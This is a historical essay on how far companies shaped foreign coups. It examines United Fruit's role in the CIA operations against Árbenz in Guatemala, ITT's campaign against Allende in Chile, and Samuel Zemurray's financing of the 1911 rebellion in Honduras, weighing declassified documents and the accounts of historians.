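United Fruit reached officials in Washington mainly through Thomas Corcoran, a lobbyist with friends throughout the government. "Your problem is not with bananas," he told the company. "You've got to handle your political problem." In May 1950, before the election that Árbenz won, Corcoran met Thomas Mann, who ran the State Department's office for Central America, to discuss how to get a centrist elected instead. Mann saw no need for special action. Corcoran also met Allen Dulles of the CIA that month, but the agency showed little interest without the State Department's approval.

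Edward Bernays, whom admirers called the father of modern public relations, ran United Fruit's publicity campaign. He tried to persuade Congress and the administration that communists were behind the attacks on the company. The campaign sent correspondents from Time, Newsweek, the New York Times and the Chicago Tribune to report on communism in Guatemala. The company's public relations director told audiences they could read "United States" wherever communist propaganda mentioned "United Fruit".

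By March 1953 Toriello was protesting to the State Department about a press campaign against Guatemala. He showed officials a newspaper for schoolchildren that he said would make its readers think the country was communist, and mentioned a magazine article he said was so false that he had considered suing. He blamed opponents of his government's reforms but did not accuse Bernays of planting either piece.

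Bernays probably had more effect on the public and Congress than on the officials who later planned the coup, because those officials had their own sources. The CIA's covert action office was already worried about communists in Guatemala in August 1950. The intelligence estimate of March 1952 also does not read like company publicity, since it calls the conflict with United Fruit a "natural consequence" of the 1944 revolution that overthrew Ubico, though one that the communists had made worse for their own purposes.

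### The abandoned plan of 1952

The clearest evidence of the company's involvement concerns PBFORTUNE, a CIA plan to arm a rebellion against Árbenz in 1952. According to an internal CIA report from that October, the project began before 12 March, when Corcoran, United Fruit's lobbyist, and another man, whose name is redacted, approached the agency's director, Walter Bedell Smith, through an aide. They asked the CIA to help a movement led by Carlos Castillo Armas and Juan Córdova Cerna. Castillo Armas was a former officer who had led a failed attack on a military base in 1950 and then bribed his way out of prison. Córdova Cerna was United Fruit's lawyer in Guatemala.

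Others besides Corcoran had the idea. The volume's introduction dates the CIA's first contingency planning to 1951, and in January 1952, weeks before the approach that the report mentions, headquarters asked for a list of communists whom a new government "would desire to eliminate immediately". Nicaragua's dictator, Anastasio Somoza, visited Washington that spring and offered to work with Castillo Armas to remove Árbenz if the Americans supplied the weapons. According to Cullather, President Truman told Smith to follow up on the offer.

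United Fruit also helped the rebels directly. Cullather writes that company officials encouraged Castillo Armas with money and arms, without saying how much. A CIA memorandum of January 1952 says only that the company had reportedly offered him aid.

A record of a meeting on 15 July 1952 gives some idea of how the costs were to be divided. Allen Dulles, by then the CIA's deputy director, and a colleague told a man identified only as "T" that they favoured "a change of management" and that his clients should pay, since their interests were at stake. T replied that legal obstacles made it hard for his clients to put up money in advance, and asked whether the CIA could advance it and be repaid later. Dulles and his colleague put off answering, but said they could arrange for weapons on credit. "T" could well be Thomas Corcoran and his clients United Fruit, but this is still a guess, because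 the State Department index to the volume does not list this document under Corcoran's name.

Five days earlier, Dulles had asked State Department officials whether they would like a different government in Guatemala, whether they would oppose one that came to power by force, and whether they wanted the CIA to bring about the change. They said yes to the first question and no to the second, and avoided a clear answer to the third. Smith wanted a firmer answer and telephoned David Bruce, the under secretary of state. Cullather says Bruce explicitly approved, but Bruce later could not recall saying anything that amounted to approval.

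Smith signed the order on 9 September. The CIA packed 250 rifles, 380 pistols, 64 machine guns and 4,500 grenades, disguised as farm machinery, ready to leave New Orleans in early October. By then Somoza had been talking about the plan. His son asked a senior American diplomat, Edward Miller, whether the "machinery" was on its way, and on 8 October the State Department called the operation off.

At that day's meeting Miller, a senior diplomat, recalled saying in July that Washington must protect a large American company almost as strongly as the US government itself, because Latin Americans did not distinguish between the two. But he had thought it too risky to supply weapons. His colleagues were surprised that an organisation, whose name is still classified, was "again mixing up in a Central American revolution", and warned the CIA not to use it as a go-between. United Fruit would fit that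 description, but others might too.

The CIA kept Castillo Armas on $3,000 a week in case it needed him later. In March 1953 about 200 men from nearby banana plantations seized the town of Salamá and held it for 17 hours. The government's reprisals destroyed Córdova Cerna's organisation and drove him to Honduras. Cullather blames American business interests, United Fruit above all, for bringing on this disaster. But censors cut parts of his account of the raid, so the published text does not explain what the company did.

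### The operation of 1953–54

In August 1953 the National Security Council's staff judged Guatemala enough of a threat to justify covert action, and the Eisenhower administration gave the job to the CIA, which had just helped to overthrow the prime minister of Iran. On 9 December Allen Dulles, now the agency's director, authorised $3 million for the operation, called PBSUCCESS. A week later the new American ambassador, John Peurifoy, had a six-hour dinner with Árbenz, who told him that the country's problem was between the fruit company and the government. UMBC repeats a story that Peurifoy's report of this dinner persuaded Eisenhower to give final approval, though Dulles had already authorised the budget.

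Planners wanted to isolate Guatemala diplomatically, damage its economy, frighten its government with propaganda and then send in Castillo Armas. He had only a few hundred men against a Guatemalan army of about 5,000. Nobody at the CIA expected him to win a war, so the planners needed the army to join him or stay out of the fighting.

In January 1954 the Guatemalan government learned of the plot. It accused a "Government of the North" of endorsing it and United Fruit of arming the plotters, and backed the charges with copies of letters, according to a press report quoted by the Office of the Historian. The State Department refused to "dignify" the accusations with an answer. The American government had in fact endorsed the plot, and Cullather's account supports the general charge that United Fruit had armed Castillo Armas, though not necessarily for this plot.

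On 1 May a clandestine radio station in Nicaragua began broadcasting to Guatemala as if from a rebel movement. Cullather is sceptical about how much it achieved. Only one Guatemalan in fifty owned a radio, and the CIA's own officers in Guatemala City complained that the signal was too weak to hear there. The planners had counted on listeners to spread rumours.

The CIA's effort to win over the Guatemalan army went badly at first. On 8 June an officer using the name Page, whose job was to persuade Guatemalan commanders to defect, reported that there was "not a ghost of a chance" while Árbenz looked so strong. The government had suspended constitutional rights that morning after a wave of arrests. But other CIA officers in the capital saw these measures as a sign of desperation, and said Guatemalan officers were complaining about being on constant alert.

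Castillo Armas crossed the border from Honduras on 17 or 18 June and made slow progress. His air support worried the Guatemalans more than his infantry did. EBSCO says that some of the planes belonged to United Fruit, but a CIA cable of 12 June describes the agency getting aircraft through Nicaragua, which was buying three F-47 fighters from the American government. The US Air Force was to deliver them in Miami about ten days later. Piero Gleijeses, whose *Shattered Hope* (1991) draws on interviews with Guatemalans who took part, argues that the army's officers refused to fight because they feared that defeating the rebels would bring in American troops.

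Árbenz resigned on 27 June, and the officers who had declined to defend him tried to keep power for themselves. His army chief of staff, Colonel Carlos Enrique Díaz, took over and then formed a junta of three officers, which lasted until 29 June. Colonel Elfego Monzón, whom the CIA had considered a possible ally since the winter, led the next junta. Castillo Armas, whom the CIA and United Fruit had both supported, did not head the junta until 8 July and became president in September.

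### How the CIA treated the company in 1954

United Fruit was much less welcome in PBSUCCESS than it had been in PBFORTUNE. On 2 June 1954 Tracy Barnes, a senior CIA officer, complained to headquarters that the State Department's intervention over the company's claim had been "unfortunately timed", because it supported the argument that Washington was acting for big capitalists. He suggested getting the claim out of the way by sending it to the World Court or another arbitrator. On 7 June Henry Holland, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, told colleagues that John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state and Allen's brother, would tell the press the next day that the dispute was only with communism.

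Two days later the CIA's planners discussed Corcoran, the company's lobbyist, who had brought the agency a rebellion to support in 1952. Their record describes his "latest" attacks on the agency, his efforts to penetrate PBSUCCESS and his "only slightly veiled threats" to make trouble for it in Congress. They ordered that nobody speak to him without the director's permission.

Holland's statement was meant for the public and proves little about motives. The other two documents were secret messages between people who had no need to pretend to one another, and both treat the company as a nuisance. But they were written in the last month of the operation by the people running it, so they are weaker evidence of why the administration had chosen to act the previous August.

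The break was not complete. On 4 June Barnes proposed asking United Fruit to publicise how well American firms treated their workers, which he thought was "long overdue". Córdova Cerna, a lawyer on the company's payroll, headed the political organisation behind Castillo Armas that the CIA called "the Junta". The Foreign Service Journal's statement that there is no proof of a company role in organising the 1954 coup is therefore slightly too strong, though the documents do not show that Córdova Cerna was acting on the company's instructions.

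### Did the Dulles brothers own shares?

EBSCO goes further than The Foreign Service Journal and says the brothers were heavily invested in United Fruit, as was the Lodge family, one of whom was Eisenhower's ambassador to the United Nations. Neither source gives a number of shares or a date of purchase. Without a document showing such details, the claim is unproven, though it could be true.

Even if the Dulles brothers did own United Fruit shares, that explains less than people tend to assume. The US government first approved a plot against Árbenz in 1952, under Truman, when Walter Bedell Smith ran the CIA and John Foster Dulles was not yet in charge of foreign policy. The case for the company's influence that year rests on a documented approach by its lobbyist, Thomas Corcoran, and does not depend on the brothers owning shares. In 1954, when both brothers were in power, Allen Dulles's CIA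 shut Corcoran out.

### What the historians disagree about

Schlesinger and Kinzer called the company's part decisive in *Bitter Fruit*, published in 1982, long before the CIA released its files. The files have since confirmed a good deal of what they suspected about lobbying and support for the rebels, but not that the company's part was decisive. In 1952, when United Fruit's side had the most influence, the State Department still called off the plot against Árbenz, less than two weeks after Nicaragua's ambassador had raised it with a department official. The plot that succeeded began after two events unrelated to the banana business, a change of president and a success in Iran.

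Richard Immerman's *The CIA in Guatemala*, also from 1982, and Gleijeses's *Shattered Hope* both treat fear of communism as the main American motive, but they differ on how mistaken that fear was. Immerman argues that American officials saw the world through the Cold War and mistook a nationalist reformer for a communist threat. Gleijeses found that the Americans were right that Árbenz was close to the communists but wrong about Moscow's role. After the coup, researchers searched the Guatemalan communist party's captured records for Soviet money or instructions and found none. According to Cullather, Gleijeses traced only one Soviet contact with the Árbenz government, an attempt to buy bananas, which failed because the Guatemalans could not ship them without United Fruit.

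The declassified papers mostly support this view, but they also show that American officials judged how communist Guatemala was partly by how it treated American companies. Arévalo's handling of United Fruit helped convince the State Department that his nationalism had gone too far. In August 1953 the department's Latin American bureau warned the National Security Council of communist control and the "elimination of American economic interests" in the same sentence. When Toriello called in March 1953, the assistant secretary, John Cabot, told him that the company's land was a "subsidiary" problem next to communism, then handed him a formal note about that land. So United Fruit could influence policy without persuading anyone, because it was the most visible American property in the country.

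Cullather concludes that the company "played only a contributing role in shaping policy". He suggests that the influence sometimes ran the other way. In 1951, for example, the State Department had an antitrust case against United Fruit put on hold because it wanted the company strong in Guatemala. His judgement deserves weight because he had access to far more of the files than anyone outside the CIA. But he had only a year to deal with more than 180,000 pages, and he chose to leave aside the operation's finances, including whole boxes of receipts and ledgers. If United Fruit paid for more of the rebellion than anyone has shown, those boxes might contain the evidence. He also warns that CIA officers often knew little about why the White House and the State Department decided as they did.

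A fourth explanation focuses on the Guatemalan army. Several hundred rebels could not have beaten it, and the CIA had said from the beginning that only the army could change the government quickly. Gleijeses argues that the United States attacked mainly out of fear of communism, and he gives the officers a large share of the responsibility for the attack's success. In his account, they gave way because they feared the United States, and United Fruit could not have frightened them that way by itself.

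## What did ITT do against Allende?

ITT had owned 70 per cent of Chile's telephone company since 1930, and the telephone company was one of ITT's biggest earners abroad, according to *ITT in Chile*, an article written about eighteen months into Allende's presidency. The article says ITT's total assets equalled the combined national product of Chile and five other Latin American countries. Jack Blum, who investigated ITT before the coup, calls it "a very large and very powerful conglomerate" in Tax Justice Network's *Jack Blum ITT and Chile* (2024). But ITT never dominated Chile as United Fruit dominated Guatemala. Copper brought in four-fifths of Chile's foreign exchange, and other American companies mined most of it.

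There is plenty of evidence about ITT's campaign against Allende in 1970, but very little that connects the company to the coup that overthrew him three years later, though people often treat the two as one story.

### The ITT papers

Much of the evidence comes from internal ITT memos that the American columnist Jack Anderson published in March 1972, in which executives reported their conversations about Chile. The memos are good evidence of what ITT wanted but weaker evidence of what the American government intended, because a lobbyist writing to his chairman has an incentive to make his contacts sound useful.

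The Senate Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations investigated, and at first it believed the CIA. An unnamed senator told reporters that the panel was satisfied for the time being that the agency and ITT had only exchanged information before the election, according to the Monroe News-Star. The panel's final report, *International Telephone and Telegraph Company and Chile, 1970-71* (1973), came out less than three months before the coup. It was harsher, finding that ITT's highest officials had "sought to engage the CIA" in a secret plan to manipulate the election, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Discreet Lies of ITT*. ITT replied that it had a constitutional right to approach its government and a duty to protect its shareholders and employees.

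"Sought to engage" was as far as the senators could go in 1973, when they had little hard evidence. Two years later the Church Committee's staff, with access to CIA files, established that the agency had helped ITT to get its money to Chile. The staff's dates give this sequence of proposals and refusals:

| Date | Proposal | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 1970 | Harold Geneen, ITT's chairman, asks the CIA to pass company money to Jorge Alessandri, Allende's conservative rival | The CIA will not carry the money but advises ITT on how to send it |
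| 9 September 1970 | Geneen offers up to $1 million for a government plan to block Allende in the Chilean Congress | The government does not take it; accounts differ on whether anyone answered |
| 29 September 1970 | A CIA official asks ITT to help disrupt Chile's economy | ITT declines |
| October 1970, though 1971 is likelier | ITT sends the White House an 18-point plan against Allende | The White House rejects it |

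### Money for Alessandri

A group of American businessmen in Chile had made an offer like Geneen's in 1964, when Allende also ran for president. They proposed giving Washington $1.5 million to spend secretly against him. The officials who approved covert action turned the offer down because they considered it neither secure nor honourable. The CIA then disguised some of its own money as private money and had a businessman pass it to Allende's opponents. The CIA paid for more than half of Eduardo Frei's winning campaign without telling him.

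John McCone, the former CIA director on ITT's board, knew about all this and told Geneen. In 1970 McCone was still a consultant to the agency.

Washington was more cautious that year. In March the 40 Committee, a group of senior officials who reviewed covert action, decided to support no candidate and to pay only for "spoiling" operations, mostly propaganda against Allende. Other companies had already asked for more. *Why Did the U.S. Government Not Take More Vigorous Political Action Measures*, a White House staff paper written after the election, describes how the chairman of Anaconda, a copper company, asked the government in April to help Alessandri. Charles Meyer, the assistant secretary of state for Latin America, answered that it saddened him to hear an American company suggest "gross intervention" in another country's politics. Edward Korry, the ambassador in Santiago, thought any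 large sum would be "as discreet as a moon launch". In June Don Kendall, the head of PepsiCo, also urged the government to put a lot of money into Alessandri's campaign.

On 16 July, Geneen made his own request to William Broe, who ran the CIA's Western Hemisphere division. The fullest account of their meeting is in *Chile* (Warren, 1978), a memorandum to the CIA's director from the head of its Latin America division. Geneen said that ITT had decided to help Alessandri, and asked whether the agency would pass on money from ITT and other American companies or, if not, advise on the best way to send it. He argued that the US government should get involved in the election because it had guaranteed American investment in Chile. Broe refused to handle the money but agreed to look into ways of getting it to Chile. He added that Washington supported no candidate but was "most anxious" for Allende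 to lose.

The CIA's records and the Senate's findings differ on who started this. Warren insists that ITT did, through a phone call from McCone to Richard Helms, the agency's director. According to the Church Committee, a CIA officer in Santiago had already told ITT's representatives in July that Alessandri could use money, and had named someone who could deliver it safely. But McCone also spoke with Helms about Chile several times after an ITT board meeting in June, so the committee's dates do not settle who spoke first. ITT needed little persuading, and the CIA officer made it easier for the company to act.

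ITT eventually gave $250,000 to Alessandri's campaign and $100,000 to the National Party, which supported him. The party's money went through a channel that used two of the CIA's Chilean agents, who were also receiving agency money for the spoiling campaign. Other American companies gave about $350,000 more, which the CIA knew about but did not help with. The agency spent between $800,000 and $1 million on the election. The CIA estimated that Cuba gave Allende's campaign about $350,000, roughly as much as ITT gave to the other side. The Soviet Union also gave Allende money, but the CIA could not determine how much.

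American policy ruled out covert support for any candidate, but the CIA was advising ITT on how to provide it. The CIA's station chief told Korry about the advice on Alessandri but not about the help with the National Party. The Church Committee's staff pointed out that this arrangement kept all the risks of exposure but removed many of the controls that applied to the CIA's own operations.

The money probably did Alessandri little good. Helms had warned Kissinger in June that the campaign was too loosely organised for money to have much effect, and a paper for the 40 Committee that month described its staff as "incompetents" who wasted what they had. Alessandri's support had already fallen from 44 per cent in a January poll to about 36 per cent by early summer. He finished with 34.9 per cent in September, so ITT's money did not reverse the decline, though it may have slowed it. Allende beat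 him by only 39,000 votes out of about three million, and if Alessandri had won, ITT could fairly have claimed that it helped choose Chile's president.

### The seven weeks before Congress voted

No candidate had won a majority, so the Chilean Congress had to choose between Allende and Alessandri on 24 October. On 9 September, at a board meeting in New York, Geneen told McCone that he would put up to $1 million into any American government plan to form a coalition against Allende in that Congress.

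Accounts differ on what happened next. In the Church Committee's chronology, McCone agreed to convey the offer, met Kissinger and Helms several days later, and got no response from either. The ITT papers describe a conversation between a company executive named Neal and Viron Vaky, an aide to Kissinger. According to *Chile: the balanced view*, a collection of articles about the Allende years, the aide who received the offer never passed it on. Kissinger wrote in his memoir that he had rejected the money.

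ITT may have used two routes, with Vaky holding back one message while McCone delivered another in person. Kissinger's refusal is harder to reconcile with McCone's failure to get an answer. Kissinger's version deserves the least trust because he was writing for the public after ITT had become a scandal, when a firm refusal looked better than silence. The committee's main text also describes an offer of $1 million to the CIA during the election campaign, which could be a separate offer or the same one misdated. The government did not accept the money in any of these accounts.

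The CIA soon had much more money of its own. On 15 September President Nixon ordered Helms to prevent Allende from taking office. Helms's handwritten notes of the meeting include "Ten million dollars available, more if necessary", "No involvement of Embassy" and "Make the economy scream". Gregory Treverton, a member of the Church Committee's staff, read them out at the committee's public hearing in December 1975.

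From then on the government's effort ran on two tracks. Track I, under the 40 Committee, used propaganda, economic pressure and political persuasion. The preferred scheme was for Congress to elect Alessandri, who would resign at once so that Frei could legally run in a new election. The committee set aside $250,000 for this, but the only suggested use was to bribe Chilean congressmen, and officials quickly saw that this would not work. Frei refused to interfere with the constitutional process.

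Track II was Nixon's secret order to the CIA to organise a military coup without telling the State Department, the Defense Department or the ambassador. CIA officers made 21 contacts with Chilean military and police officers between 5 and 20 October, and gave three sub-machine guns to one group of plotters. Every group planned to begin by removing General René Schneider, the army's commander, who opposed any coup. On 22 October another group, whose plans the CIA had stopped supporting about a week earlier, tried to kidnap Schneider and fatally shot him. Chile's Congress elected Allende two days later by 153 votes to 35.

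The two tracks overlapped. Korry, who knew nothing of Track II, also had permission to encourage a coup, as long as Frei agreed to it.

The Church Committee does not connect ITT with the plotting officers. But CIA's *Track II*, the agency's list of what it did under Nixon's order, begins with an approach to a senior ITT representative in New York about the "economic aspects" of keeping Allende from the presidency. ITT's papers seem to describe the same approach. E. J. Gerrity, a senior vice-president, reported to Geneen that on 28 September Broe had outlined a programme "aimed at inducing economic collapse" in Chile before Congress voted.

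The Church Committee dates Broe's meeting with ITT to 29 September and treats it as part of Track I, because the 40 Committee agreed that day to enlist American businesses. If Gerrity's date is right, Broe asked for ITT's help a day before the 40 Committee agreed to seek it, and the CIA's list is more likely to be right. Either way, company and agency records agree that the government wanted ITT's help to damage the Chilean economy.

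ITT did not help with the plan. According to the committee's chronology, the company rejected it, but according to the committee's main text, which relies on CIA documents, ITT took note of what Broe said and did not act on it. An economic collapse would have hurt ITT's own telephone company, which may be why Geneen's people were less enthusiastic about this than about paying politicians. The U.S. government went ahead without them, moving to cut off credit to Chile and pressing other firms to reduce their investment. A financial panic followed, but it did not change the vote in Chile's Congress or persuade the army to intervene.

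### ITT and Allende in office

On 29 September 1971, almost eleven months after Allende's inauguration, his government took over management of the telephone company. ITT still owned its share but no longer controlled the business.

According to the Church Committee's chronology, ITT sent the White House an 18-point plan meant to ensure that Allende did not "get through the crucial next six months". The White House rejected it. The chronology dates the plan to October 1970, which is probably a mistake, because Allende was not yet president and ITT was still trying to stop him from becoming president. The wording fits October 1971 much better, just after the takeover. If that date is right, the plan is the clearest evidence that ITT wanted to bring down a sitting president as well as defeat a candidate.

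ITT's other known activity in these years was supporting the Santiago newspaper *El Mercurio*, which it continued to do after Allende took office. The Church Committee does not give an amount for ITT's support. The CIA's support for the paper came to $1.5 million.

Warren writes that the CIA stayed in irregular contact with ITT after the inauguration, but that the two only exchanged information and ran no joint programme. This may be true, but the CIA had at first also described its dealings with ITT before the 1970 election as "exchanging information", when it was in fact telling the company how to pay a candidate.

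ITT's scheming probably weakened its own bargaining position more than it weakened Allende. In May 1972, two months after the company's papers were published, Allende asked the Chilean Congress to expropriate its share of the telephone business. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Chile to the Department of State*, on 10 July he sharply criticised ITT's conduct to an American diplomat and said he had found it hard to resist pressure from within his government to confiscate the company's assets. Even so, he offered to support an appraisal of the property by an international commission.

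### The money and pressure that came from Washington

The American government did far more than ITT to weaken Allende once he was president. The 40 Committee approved over $7 million for his opponents, including nearly $4 million for political parties. The Christian Democrats and the National Party used CIA money to buy their own radio stations and newspapers. Smaller sums went to business associations, some of which supported the truck owners whose strikes in 1972 and 1973 helped paralyse the country. The 40 Committee never approved money for the strikers. In November 1972 the CIA learned that one of the groups it funded had given the strikers $2,800, against the CIA's rules. The agency rebuked the group but gave it more money the next month.

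The US government also put pressure on Chile's economy. American development aid fell from $35 million in 1969 to $1.5 million in 1971, and the World Bank made no new loans between 1970 and 1973. Short-term credit from American banks dropped from around $300 million under President Frei to around $30 million in 1972, which made it hard to buy spare parts. By the end of that year, almost a third of the diesel trucks at Chile's Chuquicamata copper mine were out of service for lack of parts or tyres.

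How much of this the American government caused is disputed. *Chile: the balanced view* calls the phrase "invisible blockade" somewhat exaggerated for the second half of 1971, when lenders deferred new projects but kept paying out loans they had already agreed. According to an ITT memorandum it cites, the government had made no effort by October 1971 to influence private banks. The memorandum is useful evidence because ITT would have welcomed such an effort and had no reason to deny it internally. A Bank of America representative told senators that short-term credits had stayed near their 1970 level until December 1971, and bankers blamed the later cuts on Chile's worsening economy. But the economy was worsening partly because other lenders, under American influence, had stopped making new loans. The Church Committee's staff concluded that opposition to Allende drove American economic policy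 more than any technical judgement of Chile's finances did.

### What the Senate staff found about the coup

The Church Committee's staff found no evidence of direct covert US involvement in the coup of 11 September 1973, but they also reported that the CIA had rebuilt its network of informants in the Chilean armed forces after Track II failed. By January 1972 the CIA was in contact, through an intermediary, with the leader of the group it thought most likely to mount a successful coup. It received reports on the planning of the actual coup throughout July, August and September 1973.

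Some of what the CIA did went beyond gathering intelligence. In December 1971 it gave a Chilean officer a packet of material, including a forged letter, to alarm the army about Cuban influence. It also drew up lists of people to arrest and buildings to seize in a coup, though it said it never gave them to the Chilean military. In November 1971 the CIA's Santiago station suggested that the ultimate purpose of its work with the military should be a coup. Headquarters rejected the idea because the 40 Committee had not approved it, but admitted that it was hard to draw a firm line between watching plotters and joining them.

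The staff thought that Chilean officers had probably got the impression that Washington would not mind a coup. This seems right, because many of the officers knew that the United States had wanted one in 1970. In testimony that Warren attached to his memorandum, William Nelson, then the CIA's head of operations, told the committee that the agency had neither encouraged nor supported the coup, and blamed Allende's "ruinous economic policies" for it. Nelson was defending his own agency, but the committee's staff independently concluded that it had not been directly involved.

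A finding of "no evidence" does not prove that nothing happened. The staff called their judgements tentative, and they had not yet received the minutes of two groups of officials that had discussed policy towards Chile. The record may also have gaps on ITT, since a private conversation between an executive and an official might not appear in government files.

The staff report does not describe ITT playing any part in the coup. Its account of 1973 mostly covers what Chileans did. Allende's coalition won 43.4 per cent of the vote in the March congressional elections, which left the opposition without the two-thirds of the Senate it needed to impeach him. Copper workers, doctors, teachers, truckers and shopkeepers went on strike. Rebel troops attacked the presidential palace on 29 June and surrendered. In late August General Carlos Prats resigned as defence minister and army commander. His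 replacement, General Augusto Pinochet, led the junta that took power less than three weeks later. Allende died during the coup, reportedly by suicide.

### How much of Allende's fall was ITT's doing?

The American government refused nearly everything ITT proposed. It would not pass on the company's money in July 1970, did not take the million dollars in September and rejected the 18-point plan. It had also turned Anaconda down. The 28-page White House staff paper on why the government had not done more to stop Allende does not mention ITT. The reasons it gives are disagreement about how dangerous he was, fear of exposure, confidence that Alessandri would win, and the distractions of Cambodia and the Middle East. When the government did act, in September 1970, its stated reasons were about the Cold War. Kissinger told reporters that a communist Chile would border Argentina, Peru and Bolivia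 and cause "massive problems" for the United States.

Companies had been pressing the government about Chile for more than a year before it acted. In April 1969 the 40 Committee heard that a friend of "higher authority", which meant the president, wanted help for Alessandri. American policy after 1970 also openly served company interests. One aim was to uphold the principle that American firms should be compensated if Allende nationalised them. Chile's expropriations were much of the reason for the general policy that Nixon announced in January 1972, under which a country that took American property without reasonable compensation could lose aid and American support for its loans.

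But that policy had more to do with the dispute over copper than with the one over ITT's telephone company. In September 1971 Allende announced that Chile would deduct "excess profits" from what it paid the copper companies, which by Chile's calculations left some of them owing it money. Yet the timing of American pressure suggests that company claims were not the only reason for it. The US Export-Import Bank deferred a $21 million credit for Boeing airliners in August 1971, supposedly until the copper dispute was settled, but it had first announced the decision in May, before Chile nationalised the mines.

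ITT probably made little difference to whether the American government opposed Allende. Nixon had strong reasons of his own, and far more money than Geneen was offering. The company mattered more in the 1970 election, where it gave a candidate direct support that American policy barred the CIA from giving. It failed to keep Allende out, and the Senate staff's findings do not tie it to the officers who removed him three years later. The main uncertainty is how much ITT paid to support *El Mercurio*, which the CIA credited with helping prepare the way for the coup.

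## Has a company ever removed a ruler without its own government?

ITT and United Fruit both sought Washington's help, and the East India Company's soldiers reached Calcutta in a Royal Navy convoy. Among the well-known cases, Honduras in 1911 comes closest to a company acting alone. Samuel Zemurray, an American banana grower, paid for a rebellion there while his own government was trying to conclude a treaty with the president he wanted to remove. The British South Africa Company used its own troops twice in the 1890s, destroying the Ndebele kingdom in 1893 and failing to take the Transvaal two years later. In 2004 private backers financed a coup attempt in Equatorial Guinea, but Zimbabwe arrested most of the soldiers before they arrived. Governments influenced the outcome of all four attempts, and in Honduras an American envoy chose the next president.

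### Why Zemurray wanted a new president

Zemurray came to Alabama at fifteen from what is now Moldova. According to Kinzer (2016), in *The ousting of the president of Honduras, 1911*, he made his first fortune selling overripe bananas that sailors were throwing into the sea, then borrowed half a million dollars and bought 15,000 acres in Honduras. His Cuyamel Fruit Company competed with United Fruit, which he later ran.

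Honduras owed more than $120 million, largely to British creditors. President Taft's administration wanted New York bankers led by J. P. Morgan to refinance the debt, secured by Honduran customs revenue under American control. *A dispatch from the banana wars* (Sen, 2024), which retells a 1933 Fortune magazine article, reports that Zemurray was importing materials for a railway and did not want to pay duty on them. A Library of Congress history on countrystudies.us mentions a different grievance. In 1910 President Miguel Dávila gave the Vaccaro brothers, who also grew bananas, a railway concession that banned any competing line within twenty kilometres. Kinzer adds that Dávila wanted to tax foreign businesses and limit how much land they could own.

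All of these could be true, but Zemurray had already helped finance an invasion of Honduras in 1908, before the railway concession or the loan agreement existed. He seems to have wanted a friendlier president from early on, and the treaty made this urgent.

Dávila was an easy target. He had become president in 1907, after Nicaragua's army drove out General Manuel Bonilla and American diplomats helped arrange a compromise. Kinzer calls him a protégé of Nicaragua's president, José Santos Zelaya, and thinks Zelaya's fall in 1909 left Dávila exposed. But according to the Library of Congress history, Zelaya distrusted Dávila and plotted with El Salvador to oust him, so Dávila may have had little protection from Zelaya even before 1909.

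Bonilla wanted the presidency back but had no money. In a letter from the spring of 1910, he said he would not rebel against Dávila without "the decided assistance of El Amigo" (the friend), whom Kinzer identifies as Zemurray. The letter is unusually good evidence that a company's help was necessary, because the rebel leader said so privately before the rebellion.

Zemurray hired Lee Christmas, an American mercenary who had run the Honduran police under Bonilla, and bought the *Hornet*, a surplus navy ship. The US Secret Service was watching them, since American law forbade launching a war against a friendly country from American soil. Federal inspectors searched the ship in New Orleans but found only food, coal and twenty men, so they had to let it go. It waited just outside American waters. On the night of 23 December, the agents following Christmas and Bonilla gave up at about two in the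 morning outside a brothel. The two men then took Zemurray's yacht to an island where Zemurray had hidden rifles and ammunition. By dawn they had loaded the *Hornet* and sailed.

### How Dávila lost office

The rebels took the island of Roatán on New Year's Eve after its garrison fired one shot, then captured the port of Trujillo. At first this helped bring about the loan treaty Zemurray opposed. When the Honduran minister in Washington heard about Trujillo, he went to the State Department and signed it.

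Two American warships, the *Tacoma* and the *Marietta*, were nearby, and the navy soon seized the *Hornet*. Kinzer credits Captain George Cooper of the *Marietta* with the seizure. But according to a newspaper report from the time, Utah Digital Newspapers' *Can't Fool with Americans*, the *Tacoma*'s commander took the ship after two hours of defiance from Bonilla and put the rebel crew ashore. The rebels kept fighting on land.

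On 17 January Christmas told Cooper that the State Department had known the rebels' plans from the beginning and had "practically encouraged" them. Cooper reported this to Washington, and nobody there contradicted it. Kinzer concludes that Christmas was right, but an unanswered dispatch is weak evidence, particularly when the claim came from a mercenary who had good reason to make an American captain think he had official backing. American officials did know about the plot, since their agents had followed the plotters around New Orleans. But they had also searched the ship and then seized it, which is hard to reconcile with encouraging the rebellion.

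The navy did help the rebels at La Ceiba, the main town on the coast, whether or not it meant to. Cooper declared the town a neutral zone and forbade fighting inside it, so General Francisco Guerrero, who commanded the garrison, could not use his defences and had to attack the rebels in the open. Hundreds of men fought on each side on 25 January. The rebels won with the help of a machine gun, and Guerrero died.

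By then the rebellion was larger than Zemurray's expedition. Two days after the battle, the American minister in Honduras reported that Bonilla's partisans had also taken a town on the Nicaraguan border, at the other end of the country (McCreery, 1911, *The American Minister to the Secretary of State*). The later peace agreement also mentions rebel forces in several inland departments.

On 26 January, the day after Dávila's army lost La Ceiba, the Senate received Taft's message asking it to approve the loan treaty (U.S. State Department, *Message from the President of the United States transmitting a Loan Convention*, 1911). Taft argued that taking customs collection out of local hands would remove one of the main reasons for revolutions in Honduras, because rebels fought to control the customs houses and their revenue. It seems unlikely that the White House wanted a rebellion at that moment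 against the government that had just signed its treaty. Kinzer thinks officials were ambivalent at first but soon decided that Bonilla would be more cooperative than Dávila, whom they distrusted. The documents fit his account better than the idea of a plot planned in Washington.

Dávila then gave up and told the American minister that he was "ready to deliver the presidency to any person designated by the United States". He also asked his congress to approve the loan. Congress refused, by 32 votes to 4 in Kinzer's account and 33 to 5 in the Library of Congress history. According to the University of Central Arkansas' chronology of the country's conflicts, *Honduras (1902-present)*, on 28 January Dávila asked the United States to intervene, and Taft called for a ceasefire three days later. The two sides agreed to one on 8 February, after about 1,000 people had died.

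Kinzer writes that a "fiat issued in Washington", not Lee Christmas, defeated Dávila, because the American ban on further fighting left Dávila with an army he could not use. This is about half right. Dávila had asked for the intervention himself because Christmas had just beaten his troops.

### The settlement aboard the *Tacoma*

Sen's article, following Fortune, says the rebels shot their way to Tegucigalpa, the capital, and put Bonilla back in the presidency. The American documents instead describe peace talks between delegates of Bonilla and Dávila, which began aboard the *Tacoma* on 21 February. Thomas Dawson, Taft's special envoy, chaired the talks. He opened by saying that the United States had no preference between the two sides, according to the U.S. State Department's *Extract from the minutes of the peace conference held at Puerto Cortes* (1911).

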